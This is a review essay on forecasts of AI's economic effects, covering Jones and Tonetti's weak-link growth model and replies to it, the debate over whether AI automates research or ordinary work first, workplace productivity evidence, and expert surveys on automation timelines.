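Jones's May 2026 slides raise growth on the fast path to 13% by 2040. Income can grow without limit on that path only if no task requires a person. If 3% of tasks always need a person, growth eventually falls back to about 0.5% a year, the rate at which Jones and Tonetti assume people improve. On the slow path, these two cases look the same for the next 75 years, so today's growth figures don't indicate which one is coming.

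#### Replies to the weak-link argument

In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) points out that nothing in the model is specific to AI. A single stock of ideas makes machines better at every task, so nobody in the model can direct research at bottlenecks, where solutions would be most valuable. The model also doesn't separate AI research from other research, which rules out AI that improves itself faster than it improves the economy. Coey suggests adding digital workers, whose numbers could grow with investment, because slow growth in human labour is the main constraint on output.

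In *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor argues that the value of σ stops mattering once people no longer do the weak-link tasks. He expects robots to match a typical person at general physical work by about 2030, because their software can already learn and most of the remaining work is ordinary hardware engineering. He therefore predicts growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, limited by things like energy supply instead of labour. Jones and Tonetti, by contrast, expect people to keep some jobs for decades, such as calming a patient with dementia through a confused night or rewiring a renovated building. The 2030 forecast seems overconfident, given how long self-driving cars took.

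Both sides agree that growth explodes if machines take over every essential task. They disagree about when that will happen, and the model can't settle this because Jones and Tonetti take the pace of automation from past data. The model is weak evidence against a capabilities takeoff of a few years, but much better evidence that such a takeoff could have little effect on GDP until near its end.

Nobody knows how much work has to stay human. If people must do a fifth of a job and AI does the rest instantly, output can rise at most fivefold, or tenfold if they must do a tenth. *AI's most important number has never been measured* notes that the published estimates of this share come from studies of how people spend their time now, so the estimates may be far above the minimum.

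### Broad automation or AI research first

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett expect very fast growth eventually, but by a different route from Davidson's. In Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, they argue that AI will change the world mainly by doing ordinary jobs. American labour productivity has grown by about 1.9% a year since 1988, and they attribute only about 0.4 percentage points of that, or 20%, to research and development. Firms and governments also spend about 20 times as much on all labour as on research labour, so automating ordinary work should be more profitable than automating research.

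They also expect research to be one of the last jobs that AI can do completely. They judged that abstract reasoning alone was enough for six of 14 tasks that medical scientists do, and for only one of the five most important. The other eight required handling samples, using equipment or running long projects with other people. By the time AI could do all this, it could do most other jobs too. People would see several waves of job losses, spread over years or even decades, before AI made science much faster.

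The 20% figure is good evidence about where AI's economic value will come from, but it doesn't show what will speed up AI. AI research could be a tiny part of the economy and still determine how soon AI can do everything else. Erdil and Barnett answer that AI research needs experiments as well as ideas, so a shortage of computing power would soon stop any acceleration that came from software alone. Their answer depends on how well labour can replace computing power, which is still unsettled.

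Medical science is also a poor guide to AI research, which involves no tissue samples. *Will explosive growth stem primarily from AI R&D* gives several reasons why AI research might come early even among jobs done at a computer:

- AI researchers earn so much that replacing them would pay even if the first capable AI were expensive to run.
- One excellent idea can make up for many failed ones, so AI that is brilliant but unreliable is still useful. A surgeon needs to be reliable every time.
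- AI companies have years of their own research records to train AI on.

*Slow takeoff for AI R&D, fast takeoff for everything else* argues that if companies put their best people and data into making AI good at AI research, their public models could perform well below their potential in unrelated jobs for a year or two. Automation would then reach teachers and novelists later and more abruptly than it reaches AI researchers, and the public would get less warning than Erdil and Barnett expect.

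Events in 2026 favour the view that AI will automate research before most other work. METR found a large speed-up inside an AI company while people were still doing most ordinary jobs. But Erdil and Barnett could still be right that the last parts of a researcher's job will be as hard to automate as anything else.

### Evidence from workplaces and growth forecasts

In early 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor concluded from the evidence that when researchers test AI with professionals in realistic work, it usually helps modestly, and more by assisting people than by replacing them. Copywriters and translators were among the few groups that had lost many jobs by then. They also cite an estimate that Americans' use of generative AI in August 2024 raised labour productivity by 0.1 to 0.9 percentage points. These figures are too old to show what the AI agents of 2026 can add.

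Narayanan and Kapoor's explanation for modest gains may still hold after the figures are out of date. In their newsletter, they write that earlier software has often already sped up the steps AI is good at, while regulation and other outside limits slow the rest. Competition can also cancel the gain: if both sides in a lawsuit use AI to produce more documents, neither is better off and the court has more to read.

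Forecasts of AI's effect on the whole economy vary more than tenfold. In 2024 the economist Daron Acemoglu estimated that AI would raise productivity by at most 0.55% and GDP by at most 0.90% over ten years. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl compared this with a thought experiment by Jones in which AI raises growth to perhaps 10% a year. Aghion and Bunel questioned some of Acemoglu's choices and estimated that AI would add 0.7 percentage points to productivity growth each year, or about 7% over the decade.

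### What experts expect, and how they have done

Expert surveys seem to support a long delay, but the answers depend heavily on the question. In late 2023, Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every possible task by 2047, and a 50% chance that all occupations would be fully automated by 2116.

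Respondents estimated when machines could do the work better and more cheaply, not when employers would use them, so the 69 years between the two dates don't measure the time needed for adoption. An occupation is a collection of tasks, so machines that outperform people at every task could also do every occupation. The date for occupations should then be no later than the date for tasks. The gap comes from the wording of the questions, perhaps because "every occupation" brings to mind nurses and judges while "every task" sounds like a technical problem. Either date alone would make the experts' views seem more settled than they were. The 2047 date was also 13 years earlier than in a similar survey in 2022.

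Forecasters need questions that somebody can settle later, so they often define a milestone by a narrow skill. The forecasting website Metaculus, for example, asked when AI would reach "human-machine intelligence parity" and defined this by exam questions in mathematics, physics and computer science. Its forecasters gave this a 95% chance of happening by 2040. Narayanan and Kapoor object that such exams are poor evidence of whether AI can replace professionals. GPT-4 reportedly scored among the top 10% on the American bar exam, but the exam mostly tests knowledge of the law, and much of a lawyer's work depends on judgement.

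People who forecast technology well may not forecast its effects well. In 2021, Daniel Kokotajlo forecast the years up to 2026. Narayanan and Kapoor call his technical predictions eerily accurate, but his predictions about society mostly pointed in the wrong direction, as he has acknowledged.
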